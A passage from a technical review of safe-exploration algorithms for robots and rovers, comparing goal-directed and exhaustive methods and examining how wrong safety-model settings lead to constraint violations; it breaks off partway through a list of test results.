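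The evidence that goal-directed exploration needs fewer measurements comes from simulations. Turchetta and colleagues first tested GoOSE on optimization. Its oracle was GP-UCB, which tries the choice with the highest upper bound on its estimated value. They compared GoOSE with SafeOpt and StageOpt on random functions of one or two inputs. GoOSE approached the best safe choice faster, especially with two inputs, where the safe set has a longer boundary and the other two methods take more measurements on parts of it that are irrelevant to the best choice.

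The next experiment used 800 generated grid worlds, 100 at each of eight sizes from 20 by 20 squares to 90 by 90. Each world had a starting square and a target. SafeMDP needed about 2.5 times as many samples as GoOSE to find a first safe path.

GoOSE needed 30.0% of SafeMDP's samples in the 64 Mars scenarios, which used terrain from 16 locations with four pairs of start and target at each. The maps were between 100 and 150 squares on a side, with each square ten metres wide. Turchetta and colleagues modelled a rover that can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but set the limit at 25 to be cautious. The savings were larger than in the grid worlds, which they put down to the larger maps, as the corridor argument predicts.

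The 30.0% figure understates the saving over a finished map. SafeMDP cannot take a target into account, so the experimenters counted its samples only until its safe set happened to include a path to it. Finishing the map would have taken more samples.

Before each exploration, however, Turchetta and colleagues tuned the rover's Gaussian process using 1,000 noisy measurements taken at random places on the map. They suggest that such data could come from satellite images. A robot in a cave or a collapsed building would not have that data, and we can't tell from the experiment how either method would perform without it.

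### SEO and the cost of travel

Wachi, Sui and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes*, had already proposed a selective explorer, which Turchetta and colleagues call SEO. Wachi and colleagues describe how a NASA rover sends pictures of its surroundings to Earth at the end of each Martian day. Operators identify scientific targets and hazards in the pictures and plan the next day's drive, typically of less than 100 metres. Wachi and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could make these decisions on the rover.

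SEO estimates two values for each certified state to which the rover could move next. The optimistic value assumes that all uncertain ground is safe, and the pessimistic value assumes that none of it is. If the two values are far apart, the reward depends on whether some uncertain ground is safe, which gives the rover a reason to find out. SEO moves to the state with the highest score, where

score = η · (optimistic value) + (1 − η) · (pessimistic value)

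and the user sets η between 0 and 1. Suppose one state has values of 6 and 5, and another has values of 10 and 4. With η = 0.5, the scores are 5.5 and 7, so the rover moves to the second state, which has more to gain from exploration. With η = 0.1, the scores are 5.1 and 4.6, and the rover prefers the first.

In 100 simulations on a simple grid, Wachi and colleagues' algorithm explored an average of 7.4% of the grid, compared with 10.6% for SafeMDP. It also collected 77% of the reward that an agent with full knowledge would have collected, compared with 70% for SafeMDP. The rewards varied a lot between runs, so the difference in exploration is more reliable than the difference in reward.

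On the Mars maps, SEO needed more samples than GoOSE, but its exploration path cost far less. This is because SEO measures at every state it passes through and accounts for the cost of moving, while GoOSE looks for an informative state and sends the rover there, even if that means driving across the whole safe set. Turchetta and colleagues note that giving lower priority to states far from the rover could change this.

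Compared with SafeMDP, SEO took about five times as much computing time per step, and GoOSE took less than half as much. A more serious drawback is that SEO isn't guaranteed to find a path to the target if one exists. It chooses states for their expected reward and doesn't actively try to learn the constraint, so it may never take the measurement that would open up a blocked route. SEO may still be the better choice for an operator who cares mainly about wear on the wheels, but if failing to arrive would mean losing the mission, the guarantee is probably worth some extra driving.

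### ASE and learning by analogy

Like most of these methods, GoOSE assumes that each action has one known result. Shinde and colleagues built on GoOSE to handle rovers that skid. An earlier paper, *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021), went further. It presents an algorithm for an agent that has to learn where its actions lead, when the same action can have different results.

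"Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies" calls its algorithm Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE) and explains it with the example of a tightrope walker. Before crossing between two skyscrapers, the walker practises on a similar rope a few feet above the ground. Falling off the practice rope does little harm, and the skill carries over to the high rope.

The agent knows beforehand which situations are analogous. Each analogy matches the possible results of an action in one state with those of an action in another, and a number Δ limits the total difference between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose a practice jump lands on its mark 40% of the time, to the left 30%, and to the right 30%. If Δ is 0, the real jump has the same probabilities. If Δ is 0.1, the real probabilities could be 35%, 30% and 35%, because the differences add up to 0.1.

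The agent also knows which actions are immediately dangerous, but it must learn which harmless-looking actions lead to a state where every remaining action is dangerous. For example, a walker who has just lost their balance has not been hurt yet, but may no longer be able to avoid falling.

ASE first computes an optimistic goal policy, the best policy if every uncertain action had the most favourable results the data allow. If everything the agent might do under this policy lies in the safe set, the agent follows the policy. Otherwise, ASE identifies the actions that would take the agent out of the safe set, and the agent tries analogous actions inside the set to learn whether it could return after leaving. If the agent has nothing left to try and still cannot certify an action, ASE treats that action as unsafe and computes a new goal policy. The optimistic goal policy serves much the same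 purpose as GoOSE's oracle.

Roderick and colleagues prove that, with high probability, ASE never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. They also prove that it acts nearly as well as the best safe policy on all but a limited number of steps. As with GoOSE, the theorem doesn't show the benefit of having a goal. They acknowledge this gap and address it with experiments.

The safety proof depends on demanding assumptions. To certify an action, ASE has to identify every state the action could lead to, and no finite number of trials can rule out an arbitrarily rare result. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume that every possible result has at least some minimum probability, and that the agent is given this minimum. This is reasonable for a robot that slips on one step in three, but much less so for a part that fails once in a million uses, because the agent would need an enormous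 number of trials to rule the failure out. The agent also needs somewhere safe to practise, so the safe set must always contain close analogues of the actions that would bring it back from the next state it tries.

ASE was tested in two simulated environments. In the grid world, the agent started on an island of seven by seven squares, with four smaller islands around it and a line of dangerous squares in between. It had to jump over the dangerous squares to reach its goal, and it slipped sideways on 60% of its moves. In the platform game, the agent started on an island of sand, ice and concrete and had to jump to two more islands, which it could reach only by jumping from concrete.

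Comparing ASE with Undirected ASE, which expands the safe set in all directions but otherwise works in the same way, tests the effect of the goal more cleanly than comparing GoOSE with SafeMDP. The measure was the number of steps on which the agent's action was clearly worse than the best safe action. ASE took far fewer such steps before settling on a good policy than Undirected ASE or any other safe algorithm tested. In the platform game, ASE explored only the right side of the first island, where the concrete was, while a safe version of R-Max, an exhaustive algorithm, did not limit itself to that side.

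None of the safe algorithms reached a dangerous state in either environment. When the safety constraints work, then, the goal saves time but cannot reduce the number of violations any further. Roderick and colleagues also ran three algorithms without safety constraints, and there the goal made a large difference. MBIE explores only states that might lie on the way to the goal, R-Max explores everything, and ε-greedy follows its current best policy but sometimes acts at random. The table shows the average number of dangerous states each one reached:

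| Algorithm | Grid world | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-Max | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |

R-Max reached about 59 times as many dangerous states as MBIE in the grid world and about 6.5 times as many in the platform game. These figures support goal-directed exploration more directly than the Mars results because they count violations rather than samples. But they come from two small environments where danger surrounds every island, so an agent that tries everything will fall off often. A goal alone reduced the harm considerably but did not make exploration safe, since 83 falls would still be far too many for a real robot.

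### SageMPC and knowing when to stop

The agents in these experiments move between separate states, whereas a car moves continuously, needs room to brake and cannot turn on the spot. Dividing its surroundings into a fine grid would take too much computing time. SageMPC, the algorithm in the 2024 paper by Prajapat and colleagues, handles such vehicles directly. It uses model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans a short stretch ahead and revises the plan as new information comes in. It is given the equations for the car's motion, but not the locations of the obstacles.

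The task takes the form of a loss function, such as the squared distance to a destination. SageMPC tracks two possible stopping places for the car. The optimistic goal is the lowest-loss place that the car might be able to reach safely, given the data so far. The pessimistic goal is the lowest-loss place that the car can already reach with certified safety. When the pessimistic goal is at least as good as the optimistic one, further exploration cannot help, so the car stops exploring and drives to the pessimistic goal.

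Suppose the destination turns out to be inside an obstacle. At first the optimistic goal is the destination itself, with a loss of 0, while the best certified stopping place is 6 metres away, with a loss of 36. As the car keeps exploring, its measurements gradually rule out the destination and the ground around it, until the optimistic goal is 3 metres away, with a loss of 9. The car can stop exploring once it has certified a stopping place that is also 3 metres away.

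Prajapat and colleagues warn that an agent can get stuck if it uses the simpler method of driving to the best certified place each time and measuring there. For example, a car whose destination is behind a wide wall might stay at the nearest point on the wall, since every certified detour takes it further away. The optimistic goal prevents this because it stays on the far side as long as the car might be able to get around the wall, which gives the car a reason to look for a way there.

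SageMPC takes its next measurement at the reachable place closest to the optimistic goal, among those where the bounds are still at least ε apart. Earlier methods had to measure where the uncertainty was greatest, which could require a long drive for little new information. Every plan must include a safe way back. For the car, this can end at any certified place where it can stand still, so the plan only needs to leave room to brake. After each measurement, SageMPC replans from the car's current position. The car returns to its safe area only if it cannot reach an informative place from where it is, which rarely happened in the simulations.

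With high probability, the car never violates the constraint and finishes after a limited number of measurements. This limit does not depend on a grid, so it contains no equivalent of N. The limit is the same for goal-directed exploration and for mapping the whole domain, so here too the theory allows for a saving but does not prove one.

Prajapat and colleagues also require that the vehicle can turn back near the edge of the certified region. They give the example of a pendulum that can swing in only one direction and cannot avoid an obstacle once it is close enough to detect it. Their method excludes such systems, whether or not the agent has a goal.

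In simulations, a simple wheeled robot did both kinds of task 40 times, in ten random environments each. It explored the whole domain without a violation when that was its task, and it reached the best safe position when it had a goal. The runs compared versions of the paper's own algorithm, for instance with and without immediate replanning, so they don't show how much exploration the goal saved. The random environments also came from a Gaussian process, the same kind of model that the robot uses to predict obstacles, which makes this a favourable test of safety.

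A simulated car then drove in three harder environments without violating the constraint in any of them. In one, the original goal was unsafe. The car detected this and settled at the best place it could reach, without exploring the whole domain. In another, a large obstacle stood between the car and its goal, and the car had to explore almost the whole domain to get around it, taking 146 measurements. Having a goal saved little exploration there because most of the domain was relevant to the task.

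An agent can also combine the two approaches. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes SNO-MDP, an algorithm in which the agent first expands its safe set, as an exhaustive mapper would, and then looks for the best policy inside it. An optional rule ends the expansion early, so the agent can turn to the task before finishing the map.

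## Whether fewer observations mean less harm

On the Mars maps, GoOSE found a first safe path with 30% of the samples that SafeMDP needed. Both algorithms send the rover only to states they have certified as safe, and the theory sets the same limit on the probability of a violation for both, so taking fewer samples doesn't necessarily mean that GoOSE exposed the rover to proportionally less danger. Whether SafeMDP's extra samples would have done any harm depends on whether the safety model is right.

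### The same guarantee for both strategies

If the user accepts a failure chance of δ = 0.01, GoOSE guarantees a probability of at least 99% that the rover never enters an unsafe state during the run. Turchetta and colleagues proved this for any heuristic, including the constant one that makes GoOSE choose its measurements as SafeMDP does. The chance of entering an unsafe state is at most 1% whether the rover stops after 300 measurements or 1,000.

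The extra 700 measurements don't raise the limit because the 1% is not a risk that the rover runs afresh each time. It is the chance that the confidence bounds are wrong anywhere, at any point in the run. If the bounds hold, every certified state really is safe, and the rover can visit as many as it likes. If they fail, the safe set may contain unsafe states, and the rover commits a violation if it enters one. So

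P(violation) = P(bounds fail) × P(rover enters an unsafe state, given that the bounds fail).

The theorem limits the first factor to δ and assumes the worst case, 1, for the second. A goal helps mainly with the second factor, because it keeps the rover off ground that the task doesn't need. When the model is right, the first factor is at most 1%, which leaves little harm for the goal to prevent.

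Experiments in which the model's assumptions held are consistent with this. Murali and colleagues tested their broad explorer on artificial grids and Martian terrain, using a valid Lipschitz constant. It found nearly three times as many safe states as a Gaussian process method, without any violations. Yang and colleagues also expanded the safe region on standard control tasks without any violations. Their method requires a "well-calibrated" model, meaning one whose predicted set of possible results for an action always includes the true result.

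Under these conditions, having a goal saves time and energy and reduces wear. That may matter a lot to the rover's operators, but it does not reduce guaranteed harm.

### When the safety model is wrong

If the model is misspecified, the 1% limit no longer applies, and every observation may carry some risk. As an illustration, suppose that each observation has an independent 0.1% chance of a violation. The chance of at least one violation in n observations is

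1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 63% for 1,000 observations and 26% for 300. The expected number of violations falls from 1 to 0.3. Here the saving in observations is also a saving in harm.

The benefit of making fewer observations depends on the risk per observation and on whether the agent can survive a violation. If each observation carries a 1% risk, the chance of at least one violation is above 99.9% for 1,000 observations and still 95% for 300. Stopping at 300 would therefore hardly help a rover that no one can repair, but it would help a machine that someone can repair after each violation, since the expected number of violations falls from 10 to 3.

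Real errors tend to cluster rather than occur independently. If the assumed Lipschitz constant is too low, for example, the model makes errors mainly where the ground is rough. An area 100 metres on each side might have a corridor ten metres wide across the middle, and the model might wrongly certify 20 of the area's 10,000 one-metre squares as safe. The corridor would contain about two of those 20 squares on average, whether they were scattered at random or formed a single patch of four squares by five. But the chance that it contained at least one would be 88% if they were scattered and only about 14% if they formed a patch. A rover that drove over every certified square would enter all 20 in either case.

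Observations at the edge of the safe set are also likely to be riskier than those in its interior. Suppose a state at the edge has an estimated score of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With β = 3, its lower bound is 0.01, so the agent certifies it as safe. If β should have been 5, the correct lower bound is −0.19, and the state may be unsafe. For an interior state with an estimated score of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the same correction only lowers the bound from 0.65 to 0.55.

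A goal-directed rover can be more likely to commit a violation than a mapper that makes more observations, if more of the rover's observations are at the edge. Suppose each observation at the edge has a 0.3% chance of a violation and each one in the interior has a 0.01% chance. A rover that heads straight for its target might make 300 observations, all at the edge, which gives it a 59% chance of at least one violation. A mapper that makes 200 observations at the edge and 800 in the interior has a 49% chance. If the mapper instead makes 700 of its 1,000 observations at the edge, its chance rises to 88%.

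SafeMDP probably resembles the last of these cases, because it measures expanders all the way around the safe set, and these usually lie near its edge. GoOSE also measures near the edge, but mostly on the side that matters for its target. So when GoOSE takes fewer samples than SafeMDP, many of the samples it avoids are likely to be risky ones. Comparing other pairs of algorithms would require counting the observations near the edge separately.

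### More exploration with fewer violations

Shinde and colleagues give a clear example where the method that explored more did less harm. Their simulated robot had to cross a square area to a goal while avoiding hazards such as craters and quicksand. In the first test, the robot moved on a grid and reached its intended square only 35% of the time. Otherwise, it slid to one of the two squares diagonally ahead, with equal probability.

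They compared their method, S.S. Explorer, with a baseline built on GoOSE, which assumes that each action has one known result. To make the comparison fairer, they let the baseline check its next intended square and replan if that square looked unsafe. Each method made 80 runs across eight environments. In the second test, the robot's position varied continuously and each move had random noise. Each method made 425 runs in that test.

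| Test and method | Runs with a violation | Runs that reached the goal | Average states explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: GoOSE-based baseline | 65% | 35% | 564 |
| Grid: S.S. Explorer | 0% | 100% | 1,747 |
| Continuous: GoOSE-based baseline | 49.8% | 41.8% | 172 |
| Continuous: S.S. Explorer | 6.82% | 70.35% | 267 |

On the grid, S.S. Explorer explored about three times as many states as the baseline and had no violations. The baseline's average is lower partly because a violation ends a run, so violations per state are a fairer comparison. The baseline had one violation for about every 870 states on the grid and every 345 in the continuous test, where S.S. Explorer had one for about every 3,900.

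Both methods pursue a goal, so the study tests the safety model rather than the breadth of exploration. The baseline's model was wrong about movement. This error matters little in the middle of the safe set, where a robot that slides sideways lands on other certified ground, but at the edge the robot can land on a hazard. S.S. Explorer certifies a square only if the other places where the robot might land are also safe.

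The baseline's violations also differed in severity. The limit on the danger score was 4 in every environment. In two runs that Shinde and colleagues illustrate, the baseline entered a state scoring 4.05 in one and 6.94 in the other.

Shinde and colleagues attribute their own method's violations and failures mainly to poor settings for the Gaussian process. They also tried making the robot less cautious by reducing β by 1%, down to a minimum of 1.45, whenever it got stuck with no state worth investigating. In the continuous test, this raised the success rate from 70.35% to 88.47% and the violation rate from 6.82% to 9.88%. The robot explored 20% more states but had 45% more violations, so the risk per state rose. Before the change, nearly all the runs that neither succeeded nor ended in a violation had ended with the robot stuck. For every six of these that the change turned into successes,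 about one more became a violation.

In another experiment, a simulated robot arm had to push its way past objects of unknown weight without tipping any of them too far. The baseline tipped an object too far in 51% of 55 runs. S.S. Explorer did so in 3.6% of runs when it assumed some randomness in the results of its pushes, and in none when it assumed slightly more. The more cautious assumption reduced its success rate from 82% to 76%.

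### Why guarantees fail in practice

Shinde and colleagues knew their baseline's model was wrong because they had programmed the random movement themselves. Outside a simulation, a model could be wrong without anyone knowing. The theorems require a value for B, the limit on how rough the safety function can be, because the multiplier β depends on it. Formally, B is an upper bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions defined by the kernel. The rougher the function is relative to the kernel, the larger its norm.

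Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reviewed the known ways of expressing this norm and found none that lets an engineer derive a value for B from realistic knowledge of a system. "Safe Bayesian optimization" refers to SafeOpt and related methods, which search for the best option while avoiding unsafe ones.

Estimating B from measurements is also difficult. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) explains that a finite set of data generally gives an underestimate. The usual estimate is the norm of the smoothest function that passes through the data, and the true function can only be as smooth or rougher. If a rover measures the ground every ten metres, it can miss a narrow ditch between two measurements, and the estimate will be too low. This is dangerous because a low B makes the bounds too narrow. The paper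 proposes estimating B from how quickly the approximation error shrinks as samples are added, but a rover would already need a safety model to collect those samples safely.

Recent algorithms still rely on the assumption. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes B as known, on the grounds that no one can certify a policy as safe without some prior knowledge of this kind. This is true, but it gives the user no way to choose a value for B.

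Many experimenters avoid the problem by setting β by hand. Turchetta and colleagues fixed it at 3 in their GoOSE experiments and wrote that this ensures safety in practice. *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (2021), which applies GoOSE to motor control, also treats 3 as sufficient. *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems* (2024) removes GoOSE's search for expanders and relies on well-chosen values of β and the other settings to keep the expansion safe. Engineers who know a machine well may be able to choose such values, but the values are harder to justify for an unfamiliar environment, where tuning β by trial and error risks the violations it is supposed to prevent.

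Fiedler and colleagues tested what happens when these values are wrong. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10. Since β is B plus a positive term, the correct multiplier was above 10, but practitioners often use 2. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials and a valid Lipschitz constant in every run. The last column of the table shows the quality of the option SafeOpt recommended, where 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the best possible option.

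| Setting | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Quality of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2, set by hand | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5, too low | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| B = 10, correct | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| B = 20, too high | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

With β = 2, the average violation rate is equivalent to a risk of about 0.2% per trial, assuming all trials are equally risky. On the worst function, the risk is about 1.7% per trial, and more than a quarter of 20-trial runs had a violation. Making few observations therefore gives little protection if the model is badly wrong for the environment.

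With B = 2.5, the average failure rate was 0.859%, within the target of at most 1%, but the rate on the worst function was 13 times the target. The average could easily mislead a user, because the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately. A rover explores one particular landscape, and its operators can't know beforehand whether the failure rate there will be high.

With the correct setting, SafeOpt had no violations but never got started in 30% of runs. This gives users a reason to choose a smaller multiplier, much as Shinde and colleagues lowered β when their robot got stuck. Safety models are therefore probably often somewhat too optimistic in practice, and when they are, the number and location of observations can affect how much harm occurs.

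*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) adds that, besides B, safety depends heavily on the kernel and its settings, such as the length-scale, and that experimenters have reported violations after getting these wrong. Many studies keep the settings fixed, but it is not always clear how to choose them for a truly unknown function. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice as long as it depends on a norm bound.

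### Guarantees that need fewer assumptions

Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative called Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). It still uses a Gaussian process to choose what to try, but not to decide what is safe. If y is a measurement at z, E is the largest possible measurement error and h is the safety threshold, LoSBO certifies every option x for which

y − E − L · d(x, z) ≥ h.

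With h = 0, L = 1 and E = 0.05, a measurement of 0.6 shows that every point within 0.55 is safe. If L and E are valid limits, the agent never violates the safety limit, however poor its Gaussian process is. On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations and failed to start in only 0.018% of runs. Its result quality was 90.90%, higher than SafeOpt's with any setting.

In these tests, LoSBO received a Lipschitz constant calculated from the true function, with 10% added. A real user would have to get this constant from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating it from data when every violation is unacceptable, because the measurements needed for the estimate would also have to be safe. There is also no proof that LoSBO will explore everything it could.

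LoSBO's safety doesn't depend on which certified option the agent tries next. Fiedler and colleagues therefore get the same guarantee against violations from a variant that always tries the certified option with the highest upper bound and makes no special effort to enlarge the safe set. As with GoOSE and SafeMDP, both kinds of explorer have the same protection when the safety assumptions hold.

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents Safe-BOCP, a method that limits the share of unsafe trials without making assumptions about the safety function. It adjusts its uncertainty bounds according to how reliable its earlier ones proved to be. The user chooses the permitted share, which must be above zero. If the safety measurements are noisy, the limit holds with a probability that the user also chooses.

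Under this guarantee, fewer trials do mean a lower limit on harm. If the permitted share of violations is 1%, a run of 1,000 trials can include up to 10, and a run of 300 up to 3. Zhang and colleagues mention a company that tests possible drugs on patients and wants to limit how many of the drugs have side effects. If the company stopped once it found a good enough drug, it would be allowed to try fewer harmful ones. The guarantee is of little use to the owner of a single rover, because one violation may destroy it.

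### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare how often goal-directed and exhaustive explorers violate safety constraints when both use the same wrong safety model. Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeMDP on samples, path cost and computing time, but not on violations.

With a correct safety model, the safety guarantee is the same with or without a goal. With no safety model, the exhaustive algorithm in Roderick and colleagues' grid world reached 59 times as many dangerous states as the goal-directed one. A wrong model lies between these cases, which suggests that a goal would prevent some violations, and more of them the worse the model is.

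This expectation could fail in particular environments. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that GoOSE expands its safe set by the same rule as SafeOpt. Given the same data and the same wrong settings, both would certify the same unsafe states as safe, and the difference in harm would depend on which of those states each one entered. A target on the far side of a rough area could lead GoOSE straight to them. An exhaustive mapper also has more chances to make a measurement outside its predicted bounds, which would show that the model is wrong. This helps only if the algorithm checks for such measurements and becomes more cautious when it finds one.

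The experiment would be fairly easy to run, because GoOSE with a constant heuristic can serve as the exhaustive mapper. A researcher could give both versions the same length-scale, deliberately set too long, and count the unsafe states each enters before finding a safe path. The exhaustive version could then continue until it finished the map, and the researcher could count the further violations.

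## Whether the information a task needs lies on the way to it

GoOSE ranks uncertain ground by how close it is to the target, and SageMPC measures as near as it can to the place it is trying to reach. Both rules work well if the most useful measurements lie near the target, but an agent with a narrow goal can still need to look in several places. Suppose a rover has to find out whether it can cross a slope of loose gravel, and there is a gentler slope of the same gravel behind its landing site. It may learn more by turning back and testing its wheels on the gentler slope than by driving up to the edge of the steeper one.

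### Targets and permitted observations

*Transductive Active Learning*, a 2024 paper by Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, distinguishes two sets of points. The target space A contains the points where an agent wants to know the value of an unknown function f, such as the safety score. The sample space S contains the points where it may take measurements. For the rover, S is the safe set, and A might be a single uncertified square. The two sets can be identical, overlap partly or share no points.

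Under the older rule, uncertainty sampling, the agent measures whichever point in S has the largest standard deviation and has no targets. *Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery* (2026) describes a version called safe uncertainty sampling, in which the learner submits the most uncertain of the certified designs to a verifier. In the 2016 Mars experiment, a rover that chose its moves this way covered only a small part of the terrain.

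Uncertainty sampling can also reduce uncertainty that doesn't matter to the task. *Risk-Aware Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) gives the extreme case of a sensor that reveals a lot about a model's parameters, but only about combinations of them that don't affect the prediction the user needs.

Under the transductive rule, the agent picks the point in S whose measurement should leave the least uncertainty about f in A. Hübotter and colleagues analyse two versions:

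- Information-based transductive learning (ITL) measures uncertainty by entropy, so it picks the point that gives the most information about all the targets jointly.
- Variance-based transductive learning (VTL) adds up the variances of the targets and picks the point that reduces the total most.

With a Gaussian process, the agent can compute both before it moves, because the variance that remains depends on where it measures and not on the result. Measuring a point x reduces the variance of a target z by

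Cov(z, x)² / (Var(x) + ρ²),

where Cov(z, x) is the covariance between the scores at z and x, and ρ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The covariance is squared, so a point where the score tends to be low when the target's is high is as useful as one where the two rise and fall together.

With one target, ITL and VTL always choose the same measurement, but with several they can differ. For example, an agent might have ten targets that it can also measure. Nine are close together and have nearly identical scores, while the tenth is far away and slightly more uncertain. VTL measures one of the nine because that reduces nine variances at once. ITL measures the tenth because learning all nine of the other scores would give little more information than learning one of them.

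If every point in S is also a target and the noise is the same everywhere, ITL makes the same choices as uncertainty sampling. Uncertainty sampling is therefore a special case of ITL, just as undirected exploration is a special case of GoOSE in which the heuristic is constant.

### An example with three points

A rover has to determine whether a point T is safe, but it is not yet allowed to drive there. It can measure P, which is next to T, or Q, which is behind the rover on the same kind of ground as T. The variance of T's score is 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and the scores at P and Q are uncorrelated with each other.

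| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Covariance with T | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Reduction in T's variance | 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.40 | 0.4² / 1.6 = 0.10 |

Uncertainty sampling would choose Q, which has the larger variance. ITL and VTL choose P, which reduces T's variance to 0.60.

For its second measurement, the rover turns round and goes to Q, the point behind it. Measuring Q would still reduce T's variance by 0.10, to 0.50, while measuring P again would reduce it by only another 0.02, because the rover already knows P's score fairly well. If the estimate for T is 1.5 throughout and β is 2, T's lower bound is −0.05 after the first measurement and 0.09 after the second, so the rover can certify T only after it has also measured Q.

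Uncertainty sampling would take the same two measurements in the opposite order and learn the same thing. But if the safe set also contained a hundred irrelevant points, each with a variance of 1 and no correlation with T, P or each other, uncertainty sampling would measure Q and all hundred of them before P. It would take 102 measurements, while the transductive rule would still need only two.

### What sampling can and cannot remove

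Even if the rover measured P and Q so often that it knew both scores exactly, T's variance would still be

1 − 0.6²/0.8 − 0.4²/1.5 ≈ 0.44.

Hübotter and colleagues call this remainder the irreducible uncertainty, η². It is zero for any point the agent can measure and usually positive for points outside S. If the estimate for T were 1.2 instead of 1.5, the lower bound could never rise above −0.13, and the rover could not certify T however often it measured P and Q. It would first have to enlarge S by certifying another point that is more informative about T.

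The main theorem bounds the variance of any target x after n measurements chosen by ITL or VTL:

σₙ²(x) ≤ η²(x) + C · γ(n) / √n.

C is a constant and γ(n) is the information capacity, the most that n measurements in S could reveal about the targets in A. The agent cannot reduce the first term, η², but the second shrinks towards zero for many common kernels as n grows. For a target inside S, η² is zero and the second term is divided by n instead of √n. If γ(n) stayed constant, halving the second term would take twice as many measurements for a target inside S and four times as many for a target outside. These are only upper bounds, but the slower rate applies to ground not yet certified as safe, which a safe explorer most needs to know about.

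A smaller target space needs fewer samples because it has a smaller capacity. In the example, two measurements can provide at most 0.35 nats of information about T (a nat is about 1.44 bits), whereas they could provide 2.48 nats about P and Q themselves. A rover that needs only T therefore has about a seventh as much to learn.

The theorem also assumes diminishing returns, meaning that earlier measurements never make a later one more useful. For ITL with a Gaussian process, this holds exactly when every point in S is a target, which is the undirected case. It can fail when the targets lie outside S. In the three-point example, measuring Q provides 0.05 nats of information about T if the rover measures it first, but 0.09 if it has already measured P. Hübotter and colleagues extend part of the analysis to cases where returns diminish only approximately, with weaker guarantees.

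A rule that evaluates only the next measurement can even fail completely. Suppose a tank overheats if exactly one of two valves is open, and each valve is open with a probability of one half. Checking one valve leaves the chance of overheating at 50%, whatever the result, while checking both shows whether the tank will overheat. The rule assigns no value to either check, so it gives no reason to start, whereas a mapper would check both valves anyway. This can't happen in a Gaussian model, where at least one measurement in any informative set is also informative alone. But real hazards often come from combinations of conditions that are harmless separately, and the mapper has an advantage in those cases.

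### Useful points outside the target

In one set of simulations, Hübotter and colleagues placed targets on a square grid of 2,500 points and plotted the first 25 measurements that ITL chose. They varied the smoothness of the function and whether the agent could measure the targets directly. ITL also measured points outside the target space in three of the four cases, all except the one with a very rough function and targets that the agent could measure. With a smooth function, points around a target help show how the function curves through it.

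ITL and VTL did better than both ordinary uncertainty sampling and a local version that measures only reachable targets. Ordinary uncertainty sampling wasted measurements on irrelevant points, and the local version missed the information outside the target space. The advantage over ordinary uncertainty sampling grew as the targets took up a smaller share of the grid.

The local version has a more basic fault when some targets lie outside S, because it may never reach the irreducible uncertainty. If the rover's targets were T and P, it would measure P forever and never go to Q. T's variance would then stay above 0.55, although 0.44 is attainable. With an estimate of 1.4 and β = 2, the rover could certify T at a variance of 0.44 but not at one above 0.55.

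Results from image classification support the same conclusion. Hübotter and colleagues selected labelled images to train a network for a narrow task, such as recognizing the digits 3, 6 and 9. Picking the images most similar to the targets worked at first, but when the method picked several images at a time, it soon fell behind random selection because the images were too much alike. ITL, which also accounts for what the chosen images have in common, did much better than either method. A learner can therefore stay too close to its targets even when no observation is dangerous.

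### Tests in safe optimization

Hübotter and colleagues also applied their rules to safe Bayesian optimization, the problem SafeOpt was designed for. They let S be the safe set and A the set of all options that might still be both safe and best. An uncertified option belongs to A if its upper bounds on safety and quality are high enough. The agent therefore uses one criterion to choose both promising safe options and those that could help certify better ones. SafeOpt keeps separate lists for these two purposes and enlarges the safe set even in directions already known to be poor.

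The comparison included ISE, a method that only expands the set of points known to be safe, from *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022). ISE looks for the safe point whose measurement reveals the most about whether some other point is safe, rather than about its exact score. A point with an estimated score of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a 31% chance of being unsafe, which gives an entropy of 0.62 nats. A point with an estimate of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4 has a less certain score but only a 0.6% chance of being unsafe, which gives an entropy of 0.04 nats, so ISE concentrates on the first point.

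ISE is designed to learn about safety everywhere and has no task. Bottero and colleagues prove that if the safe set stops growing, the agent eventually learns the score throughout the set to any accuracy, so it ends up mapping the set exhaustively. Their later paper, *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, adds a search for the best option, and the agent takes whichever measurement is more informative, about either safety or the optimum.

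Hübotter and colleagues ran three tests:

- In one dimension, a single function measured both safety and quality, and the agent had to enlarge its safe set a good deal to reach the best option. SafeOpt was much slower than ITL, even when the experimenters gave it the true Lipschitz constant.
- In two dimensions, the safe set was a round island, and the agent wanted the best view of a coral reef to the north-east. ISE did badly because it expanded towards every shore.
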